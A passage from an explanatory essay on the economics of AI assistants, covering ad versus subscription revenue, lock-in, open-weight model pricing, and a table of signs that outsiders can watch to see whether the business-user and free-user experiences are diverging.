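Narayanan and Kapur also expect companies to make their products deliberately hard to leave, so they don't conclude that users will be safe. As an example of where this might lead, they cite Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. They call it perhaps the first major release designed to function like a digital worker. They also acknowledge that consumer products with ads could become a large source of revenue.

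Both sides could therefore be right about different users, since businesses may buy finished work while people on free plans see ads. Much depends on whether the same model serves both groups. If the model that drafts contracts for a law firm also talks to a lonely student at night, the firm's preference for short, frank answers may benefit the student too. If the company trains a separate model for free users, or makes the same one warmer and more talkative for them, the student loses that protection. Providers already give many free users smaller models to save money, so they could fairly easily make the two groups' models differ more.

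Free users could also do less about it in a market with few leaders. Narayanan and Kapur think a monopoly on leading models is unlikely, because at least three companies have kept up with one another and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are good enough for a growing share of uses. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models already offered the best value at low and mid-range prices in November 2025. If a small company could run an open-weight model for the price of GPT-6 Luna, 1,000 short exchanges would cost it about 20 cents, so it could sell an ad-free assistant for a dollar or two a month. But it would have difficulty persuading people to leave an assistant that came with their phone and already had their plans stored.

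### Signs to watch

An outsider can check most of these signs without access to a company's data:

| Difference | Sign that it is lasting | Sign that it is fading |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Agents finish longer jobs with fewer interruptions | The assistant opens on a stream of suggestions or videos |
| Cost | Free plans still limit ordinary text chat | Providers lift those limits but keep them for agents and hard questions |
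| Subscriptions | The paying share of ChatGPT's users keeps rising from about 8% | Ads reach the $20 plan or pass a quarter of revenue |
| Switching | Users can move their notes, old conversations and scheduled jobs to a rival | Every leading assistant carries ads or charges people to leave |

A quarter of revenue is an arbitrary threshold, but it is well above the 2.5% to 6% that came from ads in late 2026. Someone who relies on an assistant could choose their own thresholds now, before they grow attached to it, and check every six months whether any have been crossed.

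Some warning signs have innocent explanations. A provider that lifts its limit on free messages may be passing on lower costs, and many users would benefit. The change would be more worrying if the provider also began sending notifications that users hadn't requested, or went back to charging advertisers by the view. A rising share of paying users could be falsely reassuring if it came from people who had forgotten to cancel.
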